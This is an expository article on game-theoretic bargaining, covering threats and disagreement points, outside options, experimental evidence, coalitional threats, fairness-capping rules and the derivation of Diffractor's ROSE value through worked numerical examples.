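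Now let Bob choose between two outcomes. One gives Alice 0 and himself 40 + e, where e is a small amount that may be positive or negative. The other gives Alice 60 and himself 40, and has the larger total, 100.

If e is one cent, Bob likes the first outcome best, so the fallback is (0, 40.01). The second outcome adds 59.99 to the total, and splitting this equally gives Alice just under 30 and Bob just over 70. If e is minus one cent, Bob likes the second outcome best. It is already efficient, so there is nothing to split, and Alice gets 60 and Bob 40. Lowering Bob's payoff from the first outcome by two cents therefore moves about 30 dollars from Bob to Alice.

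The CoCo value gives Alice about 30 in both cases, without this jump, because in the contest over the difference between their payoffs Bob chooses the outcome that leaves her with nothing, whether e is positive or negative. When e is negative, though, he would hurt himself by choosing it, so the CoCo value rewards him for a threat. The own-maximum rule gives him nothing for the threat, but it gives him too much as soon as he has the slightest real preference. When e is one cent, Alice needs to give him only a little more than a cent to change his mind, but under the rule she pays 30 dollars.

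So Bob has a reason to acquire tastes that hurt Alice. A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that equilibrium fallbacks in general give players an incentive to alter their preferences before bargaining starts. The commenter doesn't think the objection is very strong, because the CoCo value doesn't reward honest reports of preferences either. But the example shows that a tiny alteration can be enough, since Bob would gain 30 dollars by acquiring a one-cent preference for the outcome in which Alice gets nothing.

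In the field example, Alice's share has a jump at the point where the device is free. Bob gets 40 from keeping the field whether or not he also presses the button, so his own best choice doesn't determine whether Alice's fallback is 0 or −200, and her share could be anything from 25 to −75. The ROSE value replaces the own-maximum fallback to avoid such jumps.

### When a better alternative makes no difference

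The methods so far derive the fallback differently, but they all subtract it from the total and share the rest. In the 1980s several economists came to doubt that step after studying bargaining as a sequence of offers and replies.

The basic model is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. Alice and Bob have 100 dollars to divide. Alice makes an offer, which Bob can accept or refuse. If he refuses, he makes the next offer, and they take turns until someone accepts. A dollar received one round later is worth only 90 cents now. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is their best choice at every point the game could reach, even points it never does reach. This rules out empty threats. Alice can call an offer her last, but Bob will ignore her if he knows she would rather keep bargaining.

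Under these conditions there is only one equilibrium. If the proposer's share is x, the other player will accept 100 − x if it is worth as much as refusing and proposing in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now. Setting 100 − x equal to 0.9x gives x = 52.63, so Alice offers Bob 47.37 and he accepts. If the rounds are so short that waiting barely reduces the value of a share, the shares approach 50 each.

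Next, suppose that Bob can leave after refusing an offer and collect a fixed sum elsewhere, which economists call his outside option. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) show in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that this option has no effect on the deal if it is worth less than the 47.37 Bob would get by staying. If it is worth more, Alice offers him exactly what it is worth and keeps the rest.

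Say that the rounds are short and Alice has no outside option. Bob's share then depends on his alternative as follows.

| Bob's alternative | Bob's share if it is subtracted first | Bob's share if he can only threaten to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

If Bob can get 30 elsewhere, he might threaten to leave unless he gets 65. Alice can refuse, because she knows that he prefers 50 with her to 30 elsewhere. If he can get 60 elsewhere, he would leave rather than take 50, so she has to match the 60. She doesn't have to offer more, because 60 is all he can get by leaving. Under the outside option principle, an alternative sets a minimum for a player's share but doesn't otherwise affect it.

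Nash's subtraction is sometimes right, though. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares impatience and the risk that talks collapse as reasons to settle. In both models, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided the disagreement point is the right one for that model.

The risk model is easy to work through. Suppose that after every refusal there is a small chance p that some accident ends the talks, leaving Alice with a and Bob with b. Let A be Alice's share when she proposes and B be Bob's share when he does. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent to refusing:

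100 − A = p·b + (1 − p)·B

100 − B = p·a + (1 − p)·A

Solving these gives A = (100 − b + (1 − p)·a) / (2 − p). As p approaches zero, A approaches ½(100 + a − b), the formula Nash's rule gives when the players have money. With a = 0 and b = 30, Bob gets 65, because the accident could send him to his 30 at any time, without his choosing to leave. If the two were about to split the money equally, an accident would make Alice lose 50 and Bob only 20, so she would have more reason to settle. At 35 and 65, each would lose 35.

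The distinction matters for threats. Suppose Alice and Bob make alternating offers about the field, and Bob gets his 40 only by walking out. They split the largest total, 90, equally, because 45 is better for Bob than 40. If he then acquires the device, walking out and pressing the button still gives him 40. The harm this would do to Alice doesn't affect the deal, because Bob still wouldn't walk out. The deal is the same whether Bob has a free device, a device that costs him 50 or no device.

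But this result holds only if the harm can't start until the talks end. If Bob keeps using the field while he and Alice argue, the 40 is his income during a delay, and the model again gives 25 and 65. If he can also press the button during the talks, say once a day, then each day of delay hurts Alice and does him little harm. Her losses give her a reason to settle quickly, and he can profit from that. A union that can strike during negotiations is in a better position than one whose members can only resign.

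The principle also depends on when a player may leave. In the model above, Bob has to hear an offer from Alice before he goes, so she always has a last chance to keep him. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Avner Shaked changed this in 1987 by letting a player leave after the other side refuses an offer. Shaked had in mind markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone. The player can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes the ultimatum in some equilibria but not in others. Whether the threat works therefore depends on which equilibrium the players expect, much as it did in Chicken.

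### How people bargain in the laboratory

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle against the conventional method of subtracting each player's alternative and splitting the rest. The two predict different deals whenever a player's alternative is worth something but less than the expected deal. The outside option prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

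Later results were less favourable to the theory. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) tested every combination of different delay costs, outside options, chances that talks would end and first movers. The data largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often failed to reach an efficient deal. Those without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more.

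Subtracting the fallbacks hasn't predicted behavior well either. When bargainers divide a fixed sum, under all the usual solutions an extra dollar on your own fallback raises your share by 50 cents, and an extra dollar on your opponent's lowers it by 50 cents. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew unequal fallbacks at random, told both players what they were and had them bargain against changing opponents. Subjects responded only about half as much as predicted to both their own fallback and their opponent's. This weak response persisted with practice and with moderately higher stakes. Risk aversion couldn't explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff could.

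In a second experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made subjects earn their fallbacks by doing a dull task, which might make people feel more entitled to use them. In some pairs, both players named a demand at the same time and got only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the sum being divided. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was more than half of the sum, so an equal split would have cost that player money.

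Subjects responded least to their fallbacks when they made simultaneous demands and an equal split gave both more than their fallbacks. They came close to the full predicted response only when they could bargain freely and one fallback exceeded half the sum. Under the outside option principle, an alternative worth less than half the sum makes no difference, so these results fall between the two theories. They aren't a clean test of the principle, because the fallbacks in the free bargaining took effect when time ran out, and nobody had to choose to leave. The subjects may simply have liked equal splits and given them up when they became too expensive.

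Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, looked at this more directly. They had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, play owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could send messages and proposals at any time. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily they were taxed and how many hens the owner got if there was no agreement. An on-screen simulator showed what both players would earn from any division. In 5 of the 12 situations, an equal division of earnings would have left one player worse off than no agreement.

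Equal division was still the most frequent agreement. Some players accepted it even when it meant giving up as much as 44 per cent of what they could have had by refusing, but it became rare when the loss was 62 per cent or more. A rule called deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average. It picks the division closest to equal that leaves nobody worse off than without a deal, which is the outside option principle in a different form. Nash's solution and the rival rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky both did poorly.

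Nash's rule predicted poorly partly because the subjects compared their earnings in money. The rule ignores the scale of each player's payoffs, but scale matters to people who can see each other's payoffs and want them equal. The data are therefore evidence against using the rule to predict what students do with visible sums of money, but much weaker evidence against using it among parties who have no common unit for comparing their gains.

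Neither Navarro and Veszteg nor Anbarci and Feltovich let subjects deliberately lower someone else's fallback. The weaker response to an opponent's fallback in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 study suggests that a threat might gain about half of what the standard rules predict. But people could react quite differently to a low fallback that their opponent had caused, which these experiments didn't test.

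### Coalitions that can leave

With more than two players, a better alternative can even leave a player worse off. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied groups in which a failed round of talks might end the negotiations and leave each member with its own fallback. When everyone must agree, a member with a better fallback expects more. When a majority is enough, a better fallback lowers the member's expected payoff, either throughout or beyond a certain point. According to a University of Nottingham summary of the work, a member who would do well without a deal has to be offered more to agree, so the others form a majority without that member.

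Coalitions within the group can also threaten to make their own deal. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extend Nash's theory to include these threats and distinguish two kinds of fallback. A disagreement payoff is what a player has when no group of any kind has formed. A coalition's threat is a set of payoffs its members could get by forming a group without the others. The coalition blocks a proposed division if one of its threats would give every member strictly more.

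Like Nash's rule, their solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs, but it considers only divisions that no threat blocks. A threat has no effect if it still allows the division the players would otherwise have chosen, just as an outside option of 30 had no effect on an equal split of 100.

Ray and Vohra derive this treatment of threats from axioms, most of them adapted from Nash's. The new axiom concerns what happens when payoffs grow while the threats stay the same. Suppose two divisions are available, no coalition can block either, and the solution includes the first. Then there must be some way to scale up every player's payoffs, using the same factors for both divisions, that keeps the first in the solution.

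The condition looks almost empty, but an example shows what it excludes. Players 1 and 2 can leave and divide 2 between them. All three players together can have (3, 3, 1) or (2, 2, 4), and no player gets anything alone. Suppose a rule subtracts the average threat, 1 each for players 1 and 2, and then multiplies the results. The two divisions tie, at 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. If we double all the payoffs but not the threat, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the second division wins. Ray and Vohra show that it wins for every scaling factor above 1, so a rule that subtracts the threat breaks the axiom. A defender of subtraction could fairly ask why ties should survive such a change, but the axiom is a small demand for so definite a result.

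The remaining question is which threats a coalition can credibly make. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol can earn 100 together, Alice and Bob can earn 80 without Carol, and no other group can earn anything. If Alice and Bob can threaten to leave with any division of the 80, they must get at least 80 between them, and maximizing the product of the three payoffs gives Alice and Bob 40 each and Carol 20. Ray and Vohra object that if Alice and Bob left, they would have to bargain with each other under the same rule. They would split the 80 equally, so their only credible threat is 40 each.

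That weakens them considerably. A coalition blocks only if all its members gain, so giving either Alice or Bob 40 is enough to stop the pair from blocking. The solution is then either (40, 30, 30) or (30, 40, 30), and Carol gets 30. The Shapley value, which counts the pair's 80 in full as a contribution, would give her less than 7. The drawback of Ray and Vohra's approach is that the rule no longer picks a single outcome. In this case it doesn't determine whether Alice or Bob gets the extra 10.

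Their framework does not fully solve the problem of threats that harm other people. A "threat" in their sense specifies only what the departing members get, not what happens to those left behind, so a device like Bob's can enter only through the disagreement payoffs. With two players, their axioms also leave open whether an individual's alternative is a disagreement payoff, to be subtracted, or a threat, to be used as a floor. ROSE points, which are for games without money, do something like the second, treating the disagreement point as a limit on what one player can take from the other. Anyone who subtracts the disagreement point still has to say where it comes from, unless a baseline can be computed from the set of feasible outcomes alone. If Bob's button lowers Alice's disagreement payoff in the field example from 0 to −200, maximizing the product of gains still moves 100 dollars from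 her to him.

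## The ROSE value for two players

In the fourth post of the sequence, from September 2022, Diffractor starts with games like the one about the field, in which only Bob has a decision to make and Alice can do nothing except pay him. For these games the ROSE value gives Bob the most he could earn by pleasing himself, and gives Alice whatever remains of the largest total:

Bob's ROSE value = max B

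Alice's ROSE value = max(A + B) − max B

Bob can earn 40 by keeping the field, and the most he and Alice can earn together is 90, so he gets 40 and she gets 50. He shares the field, which earns him 30, and she pays him 10 to make up the difference, or a cent more if he needs a reason to prefer the deal. Under the CoCo value, she would pay him 35.

With Bob's device, the most he can earn is still 40, whether or not he presses the button, and the largest total is still 90. So Alice still gets 50, whereas the device lowered her CoCo value from 25 to −75. The result is the same even if pressing the button costs Bob 50. If he gets a cent's worth of pleasure from pressing it, the most he can earn rises only to 40.01, and Alice pays him 10.01 to share the field and leave the button alone.

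For the same reason, the ROSE value avoids the jump that spoiled the own-maximum rule, where a two-cent change in Bob's tastes moved $30. In that example, the ROSE value gives Bob $40.01 when he slightly prefers the outcome that leaves Alice with nothing, and $40 when he slightly prefers the other.

Bob won't take less than 40, since he can keep the field, and Alice won't take less than 0, since she can refuse to pay. Her share of the 90 therefore lies between 0 and 50, and the CoCo value gives her the midpoint, 25. If Bob gets the device, Alice can no longer guarantee herself more than −200, so the bottom of the range drops to −200 and the midpoint to −75. The top stays at 50, because it depends only on the total and on what Bob can earn himself. A rule that places Alice partway along the range gives Bob a reason to lower the bottom. The ROSE value avoids this by placing her at the top.

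The drawback is that, although sharing raises the total from 40 to 90, Alice keeps all of the extra 50. Some readers will think Bob deserves part of it, since it's his field, so giving him none needs a good argument.

### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Diffractor proves that this is the only division that satisfies five axioms. Two of them, Pareto optimality and threat resistance, appeared earlier. Maximin dominance requires that each player get at least its maximin value. Redundancy invariance is the CoCo axiom about redundant strategies, but the proof needs only a weak form of it, in which giving Bob a duplicate of an action he already has doesn't change the division. The last axiom is action monotonicity, which Diffractor rejected for games in general but applies here only to Bob.

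The proof starts from an altered version of the game and changes it back one step at a time.

1. Give Bob a new button that simply produces the payoffs (50, 40), and take away his option of keeping the field. He can now press the new button or share the field, which gives (60, 30). Alice gets at least 50 whatever he does, so by maximin dominance her value is at least 50. Bob can guarantee himself 40 with the new button, so his value is at least 40. The largest total is 90, so the values are exactly 50 and 40.

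2. Let Bob destroy as much as he likes of his own payoff or Alice's, up to some large cap, at no cost and alongside either action. By threat resistance the values stay at 50 and 40.

3. Give Bob back the option of keeping the field, which produces (0, 40). He could already produce those payoffs by pressing the new button and destroying 50 of Alice's money, so by redundancy invariance nothing changes. If he also owns the device, the same goes for "keep and press", which he could imitate by destroying 250.

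4. Take away the new button and the power to destroy. Bob has only lost actions, so by action monotonicity he gets at most 40. He can still keep the field, so by maximin dominance he gets at least 40. By Pareto optimality Alice gets the other 50. The game is now the original one.

The same steps work for any game in which only Bob has a choice. Actions that give Alice at least her ROSE value can be available from the start. Bob can imitate any other action in step 3 by destroying utility, because no action gives him more than his maximum.

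Kalai and Kalai's proof for the CoCo value also added a button that gives the desired answer and then removed it, but it relied on the assumption that both players benefit from having more actions. That assumption fails in Chicken, where having a steering wheel lets Bob pressure Alice. In the field game, Alice can only pay Bob, so she can't pressure him. Diffractor therefore thinks it is safe to assume that gaining options helps Bob and losing them hurts him.

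Supporters of the CoCo value will object to step 2, because they think Bob's new power to hurt Alice should earn him something. Anyone who dislikes threats but still wants Bob to get 65 will have to object to step 4. They must hold that Bob should get 65 instead of 40 because he has lost a button that would have let him give Alice 50 without giving up anything himself. One argument for this is that without the button he has to give up 10 to help her, and people often want something in return for a sacrifice. But under that rule, Bob would want to smash the button before the bargaining began, much as the neighbours in Kalai and Kalai's example would have wanted to break their own sprinklers.

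### Moving first

In most games Alice also has choices, so the most Bob could earn depends on what she does. The two drivers who ignored each other's threats crashed because nothing settled who chose first. If everybody knows that Alice chose first, Bob can choose his best response, and nobody has to wonder who is threatening whom.

So Diffractor has one player commit to a move first and the other choose its best reply. The player who commits first is said to have the initiative. Diffractor calculates what each player would get, does the same with the order reversed, and averages the two results so that the order favors neither player.

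In the hot-dog example, the sellers' total is 250 with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport, and 200 if they swap places.

Suppose Alice has the initiative and commits to the beach. Bob will earn 50 wherever he goes, so she pays him a cent to go to the airport, and earns 200. What she can get from a move in this way is its extractable surplus:

extractable surplus = largest total available after the move − most the other player could then earn for itself

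For the beach this is 250 − 50 = 200. For the airport it is 200 − 100 = 100, because Bob would have the beach to himself and earn 100 without her help. Alice therefore chooses the beach and gets 200, and Bob gets the remaining 50.

Now suppose Bob has the initiative. He commits to the beach, where Alice would earn 100 by joining him and also 100 by going to the airport. He pays her a cent to go to the airport, and keeps 100. (Committing to the airport would be worth only 250 − 200 = 50 to him.) Their total is then 200, but they could be making 250. So Alice offers to make sure Bob still gets his 100, plus a cent, if he goes to the airport and leaves her the beach. He accepts, and she ends up with 150.

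Alice averages 175 over the two orders, and Bob averages 75. The CoCo value gave them 150 and 100, which Diffractor had been happy with for this game. The two values differ because even this friendly game contains something like a pair of free buttons. When Alice is at the beach, Bob earns 50 in either place, but joining her lowers her payoff by 100. When Bob is at the beach, Alice earns 100 in either place, but joining him lowers his payoff by 50. Each can hurt the other without losing anything, and Bob can do more damage. The CoCo value gives Bob half the difference between 100 and 50, and the ROSE value takes away that 25.

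In both orders, the player with the initiative expects the other to simply pick whichever reply earns it the most. A cleverer opponent might instead adopt a policy in advance. In Chicken, if Alice commits to going straight, Bob's best reply is to swerve. But Bob could foresee this and adopt a policy of crashing into anyone who goes straight. Alice's best reply would then be to swerve. She could foresee that too, and adopt a policy in advance of going straight whatever policy Bob announces. Each step takes the first move away from the other player, and this can continue indefinitely.

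Diffractor argues that players who climb this ladder all end up with the same strategy, which is to hurt the other side as badly as possible unless it gives in. Once Bob adopts his policy, Alice would be better off in a car that can't turn, and Diffractor takes a player's wish for fewer options as a sign of extortion. On the bottom rung, where Alice moves and Bob just does what is best for him, the player who moves first never has that wish, so Diffractor stipulates that the climb stops there. The formula doesn't show whether a rational agent has any reason to stop there too.

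Alice's offer when Bob had the initiative relies on the same reasoning as his own offer. Each expects the other to take a cent rather than refuse out of spite. Neither needs to make a threat, because accepting either offer leaves the player who receives it slightly better off than refusing.

The payments also keep the result continuous, because Alice can offset a tiny change in Bob's tastes with a payment of about the same size.

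The selection monad, a mathematical structure, describes an agent as a rule that takes in the result of every available action and returns an action. Combining two such agents puts them in a definite order, and Diffractor could not find a natural way to use the structure to describe a game in which the players move simultaneously. That makes an ordering look less arbitrary, though it's hardly an argument that bargainers should use one.

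### Seeing the odds but not the coin

Moving second is a big advantage in some games because the second player may see what the first has done. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each say heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they say the same thing and loses 1 if they don't. The second player always wins if they hear the first player's answer. Averaging over the two orders happens to cancel this advantage, since Alice gets −1 when she moves first and 1 when she moves second, and her average of 0 is also the value of the ordinary game.

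Diffractor credits Alex Mennen with a variant in which the average gives Bob less than he can guarantee himself. Alice can now pass instead of answering, which wins her 0.5 from Bob. If she goes first and Bob hears her answer, she passes and gets 0.5. If she goes second and hears his, she matches it and gets 1. The average is 0.75, so Bob loses 0.75. But in the ordinary game Bob can keep his average loss to 0.5 or less by tossing a fair coin and saying whatever it shows, so he has no reason to accept a rule that makes him lose more.

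The ROSE value therefore lets the second player see the probabilities the first player has chosen, but not the resulting move. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to a fair coin. Alice knows that the coin is fair but not how it landed, so guessing earns her 0 on average and she passes for 0.5. If she has the initiative, she passes anyway, so she gets 0.5 in both orders. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is similarly a best reply to the other's probabilities and not to the resulting move, but here only the second player responds to the other's probabilities.

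### The formula

Write M for the largest total the two can reach together, and sA and sB for the most that Alice and Bob can extract with their best moves. Alice gets sA when she has the initiative. When Bob has it, he gets sB and she gets the rest, M − sB. Her ROSE value is the average:

Alice's ROSE value = ½sA + ½(M − sB) = ½M + ½(sA − sB)

Bob's ROSE value = ½M + ½(sB − sA)

For the hot-dog sellers, M = 250, sA = 200 and sB = 100, which again gives 175 and 75. In the field example, if Alice has the initiative, she has no move to make and can extract 90 − 40 = 50. If Bob has it, Alice has no replies to choose from, so he can extract only his own best payoff, 40. Alice therefore gets 45 + 5 = 50 and Bob gets 45 − 5 = 40, as before.

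The formula has the same form as the Shapley value for two players, with each player's payoff from having the initiative taken as that player's worth alone. Using the payoffs without the initiative instead would give the same result, because Alice would then be worth M − sB and Bob M − sA, and the difference is still sA − sB.

It also has the same form as the CoCo value, with sA − sB in place of the contest over A − B. Alice gains in the CoCo contest by lowering Bob's payoff, but here she gains only by raising what she can extract, and a free button that destroys Bob's money doesn't help her do that. If she combines her move with destroying 200 of Bob's money, the largest total after the move and the most that Bob could earn for himself both fall by 200, so the difference between them stays the same. The button also doesn't reduce what Bob can extract when he has the initiative, because Alice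 gains nothing by pressing it in reply. She can reduce his surplus only by finding a reply that she likes better for its own sake, so that he has to pay her more to give it up. The cancellation requires the harm to be the same whatever Bob does, so a threat that hurts him only if he responds in the wrong way can still earn Alice something.

In Chicken, each driver can extract 5 by committing to go straight, since the largest total is then 6 and the other driver's best reply is worth 1. Each gets 3. If Alice's car has no steering wheel, she can still extract 5, but Bob can extract only 1, by swerving, because committing to go straight would guarantee a crash. Alice's ROSE value is 3 + ½(5 − 1) = 5 and Bob's is 1, without the payment to Bob that the CoCo value required. So a player can lose by gaining an option, as Diffractor wanted to allow. This can't happen to the player with the initiative,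 who can always ignore a new move.

Each player gets at least its maximin value. When Alice has the initiative, she can commit to her maximin strategy and get at least what Bob's best reply would leave her. When Bob has it, she gets at least what she could earn by best responding to his announced probabilities, which is no less than what she could guarantee without knowing them.

Diffractor had no proof for these games as convincing as the one for the field. Copying the structure of the earlier proof gives a uniqueness result, but Diffractor said the axioms it needs are not obvious enough to be entirely satisfying. The general formula therefore has weaker support. It agrees with the proven case, has the properties Diffractor wanted, and can also be reached from an apparently unrelated idea about fairness.

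### Capping what the other side can get

Suppose Alice proposes a division of 100 dollars, and Bob can accept it or leave them both with nothing. Alice honestly thinks a fair split is 60 for her and 40 for Bob, while Bob honestly thinks it is 50 each. If Bob's policy is to accept whatever he's offered, people will offer him very little. If he refuses anything below 50, he and someone who thinks 49.99 is fair for him will both get nothing.

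Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, suggested a middle course in which Bob accepts the 60/40 split with a probability just under 5/6. Alice then expects just under 50, slightly less than she would get by offering an equal split, and Bob expects about 33. *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that the rule doesn't take away the proposer's entire gain, since the unfair offer might have been an honest mistake.

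Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a page on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an explicit version for a division of 10 dollars. Bob accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with this probability:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect 5 dollars however little it offered. An exponent of 1.01 makes lower offers slightly worse for it. Bob accepts an offer of 4 dollars about 83 per cent of the time, so the proposer expects 4.98 dollars and Bob expects 3.32. People in experiments are much harsher. In one set of results on the same page, they accepted 79 per cent of 4-dollar offers and 45 per cent of 3-dollar offers, so the proposer could expect 4.74 dollars from the first and 3.15 from the second.

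The general rule is older than this example. A player can accept an unfair bargain as long as both players do worse than they would under the fair one. In Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, two players can get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each if they reach no agreement. A player who considers (12, 12) fair should refuse (9, 14), because accepting it would reward the other player for demanding it, but can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player also gets less than 12.

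Now suppose Alice and Bob both apply the rule to each other. Alice thinks Bob's fair share of the 100 is 40, Bob thinks Alice's is 50, and neither will let the other have more. With the penalties made as small as possible, they end up at (50, 40), each getting what the other calls fair. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed this as the solution. Another replied that Alice would then have no reason to care whether Bob got 40 or 20, so a small penalty for unfairness is worth keeping.

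*Cooperative Oracles* works through a case with such a penalty. Two players would get 1 each from full cooperation, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each caps the other's payoff at 0.8 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1. The best outcome acceptable to both gives them about 0.77 each, compared with 0.8 without the penalty.

At (50, 40), Alice and Bob are wasting 10 dollars. If they agree to split that money equally, they finish with 55 and 45, which is halfway between Alice's idea of fairness and Bob's.

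The ROSE value does the same thing, with the initiative game supplying each player's idea of fairness. Alice says that it's fair for her to have the initiative, which would leave Bob with M − sA, so she caps him there. Bob says that it's fair for him to have it, so he caps Alice at M − sB. The two caps make up the disagreement point. What they leave unused is:

M − (M − sB) − (M − sA) = sA + sB − M

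Alice gets her capped amount plus half of this:

(M − sB) + ½(sA + sB − M) = ½M + ½(sA − sB)

This is her ROSE value. For the hot-dog sellers, the caps are 150 for Alice and 50 for Bob, which leaves 50 unused. Splitting it equally gives them 175 and 75. In the field game, the caps are 50 and 40. They add up to the full 90, so there is nothing left to split and the players don't disagree about what is fair.

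Sometimes both players would rather not have the initiative. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 10 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 15 and the other player 0. If Alice has the initiative, her best move is to commit to defecting and pay Bob 7 to cooperate, leaving her with 8. Bob then offers her that 8 in return for full cooperation and keeps 12 of the 20. Here each player's self-serving idea of fairness is that the other should have the initiative, so each caps the other at 8. Splitting the unused 4 gives them 10 each, again matching the formula.

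The final step, in which the players split the waste, can undermine Yudkowsky's rule, which is supposed to ensure that nobody gains by claiming that a larger share is fair. Suppose that Alice raises her claim from 60 to 70. Bob still caps her at 50, but she now caps him at 30, and when they split the unused 20 she gets 60, which is 5 more than before. The commenter who proposed the point (50, 40) noticed that blackmail could return in this way if the players went on to negotiate over improvements. The ROSE value avoids this problem only because the players don't choose their claims. Alice can't decide that 70 is fair, because the payoffs of the game determine what she would get with the initiative.

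She could still misreport the payoffs. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution on the Pareto frontier can remove every incentive to lie about one's utilities. Yudkowsky gave up a little efficiency to get honest claims. The ROSE value gives up none, so some incentive to lie remains. In the field game, Bob gains by lying. If he can persuade Alice that keeping the field is worth 60 to him instead of 40, she will pay him 30 instead of 10 to share it.

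## The ROSE value for many players and without money

The formula so far covers two players who can pay each other. Diffractor wanted a rule for any number of players, with or without money. Two steps had extended the CoCo value in this way. The first uses the Shapley formula and treats each coalition and its opponents as two big players. The second replaces money with exchange rates. Both steps can start from any two-player rule, so the obvious plan was to apply them to the ROSE value.

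### A bomb in the house

Diffractor found the fault in this plan by imagining a group house with a bomb that will explode unless somebody puts a dollar into it. In the game, the bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Each housemate gets h if the house survives and 0 if it doesn't, where h is well above 1. A sensible rule would have the housemates split the cost of the dollar.

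Diffractor's argument covers any number of housemates and doesn't calculate a particular case, but two housemates, Alice and Bob, are enough to show the problem. The bomb is the third player and the only one with a move. The largest total payoff for the three players is 2h − 1, which they get if the house survives.

The Shapley formula uses a worth for each coalition. Under the plan, a coalition's worth is its extractable surplus, which is the largest total available after its move minus the most that the other players could then earn together.

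| Coalition | What the others could earn | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | h − 1 (Bob and the bomb, no explosion) | h |
| Bob | h − 1 (Alice and the bomb, no explosion) | h |
| The bomb, exploding | 0 | 0 |
| Alice and the bomb | h (Bob) | h − 1 |
| Bob and the bomb | h (Alice) | h − 1 |
| Alice and Bob | 0 (the bomb, exploding) | 2h − 1 |
| All three | – | 2h − 1 |

Now suppose the three arrive in a random order. If the bomb comes first, it adds 0. If it comes second, it joins a housemate worth h alone and the pair is worth h − 1, so it adds −1. If it comes last, it adds (2h − 1) − (2h − 1) = 0. Its Shapley value is the average, −1/3. Alice and Bob share the rest and get h − 1/3 each.

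But the bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. A player will leave if leaving gives it more than its share, and when the bomb leaves, it destroys the house. The problem grows with the number of housemates, because the bomb adds −1 whenever it arrives neither first nor last. With nine housemates, its value is −0.8.

This extension of the ROSE value can violate the maximin value because it treats a coalition as a single player. When Bob and the bomb form a team, the rule uses only their combined payoff, and a team that would lose h in an explosion accepts a loss of 1, so Alice, on the other side, doesn't have to contribute anything. If the bomb joins her side, that side takes the loss of 1 instead. As Diffractor explains, nobody wants the bomb as a teammate, since whichever side has it must bear the loss and can't use it to get money from the other side. The two-player ROSE value always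 respects the maximin value because neither player has a teammate.

### Ranking the players

Diffractor's repair came from noticing that the Shapley formula averages over random orders of joining a coalition, much as the two-player ROSE value averages over random orders of taking the initiative. With many players, we can rank everyone at random from most initiative to least, work out what each player could extract from its place in the ranking, and average over all the rankings. This procedure is the Random-Order Surplus Extraction that gives ROSE its name.

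For three players, number them by rank, so that player 1 commits first. Write T(123) for the combined payoff of all three, T(23) for the combined payoff of players 2 and 3, and T(3) for player 3's alone. A subscript on "max" shows who is choosing. Then:

Player 1 gets max₁ { max₂ [max₃ T(123) − max₃ T(3)] − max₂ [max₃ T(23) − max₃ T(3)] }

Players 1 and 2 together get max₁,₂ [max₃ T(123) − max₃ T(3)]

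All three together get max₁,₂,₃ T(123)

Player 2's share is the second line minus the first, and player 3's is the third line minus the second.

The formulas are easiest to read from the inside out. After the first two players have committed, player 3 could choose the move it likes best and earn max₃ T(3). If the other two want it to do something else, they must pay it at least that much. The first square bracket is therefore what players 1 and 2 can keep between them after paying player 3. The second is what player 2 could get by making a deal with player 3 and ignoring player 1. Player 1 has to leave player 2 that much, and it commits to the move that makes the remainder largest.

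The later players improve on this, as the second player did in the two-player game. Player 2 promises player 1 its full amount if the two of them choose what is best for the pair, and keeps whatever that adds. Player 3 then promises the pair its full amount if everyone chooses what gives the largest total, and keeps the rest.

The general definition follows the same pattern. Diffractor uses "context" for a list of strategies, possibly randomized, to which the highest-ranked players have already committed. The contextual value V(a…b) is what the players ranked a to b can have between them, given the strategies of everybody ranked above b. If b is the last of n players:

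V(a…n) = the largest combined payoff of players a to n that player n can bring about

If somebody is ranked below b:

V(a…b) = the largest value, over b's strategies, of V(a…b+1) − V(b+1…b+1)

A group calculates what it could have with one more member, then subtracts what that member would get by acting in its own interest. The player ranked b receives the most that players 1 to b can have minus the most that players 1 to b − 1 can have. In both cases, the higher-ranked players choose their strategies to maximize the group's value. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all n! rankings.

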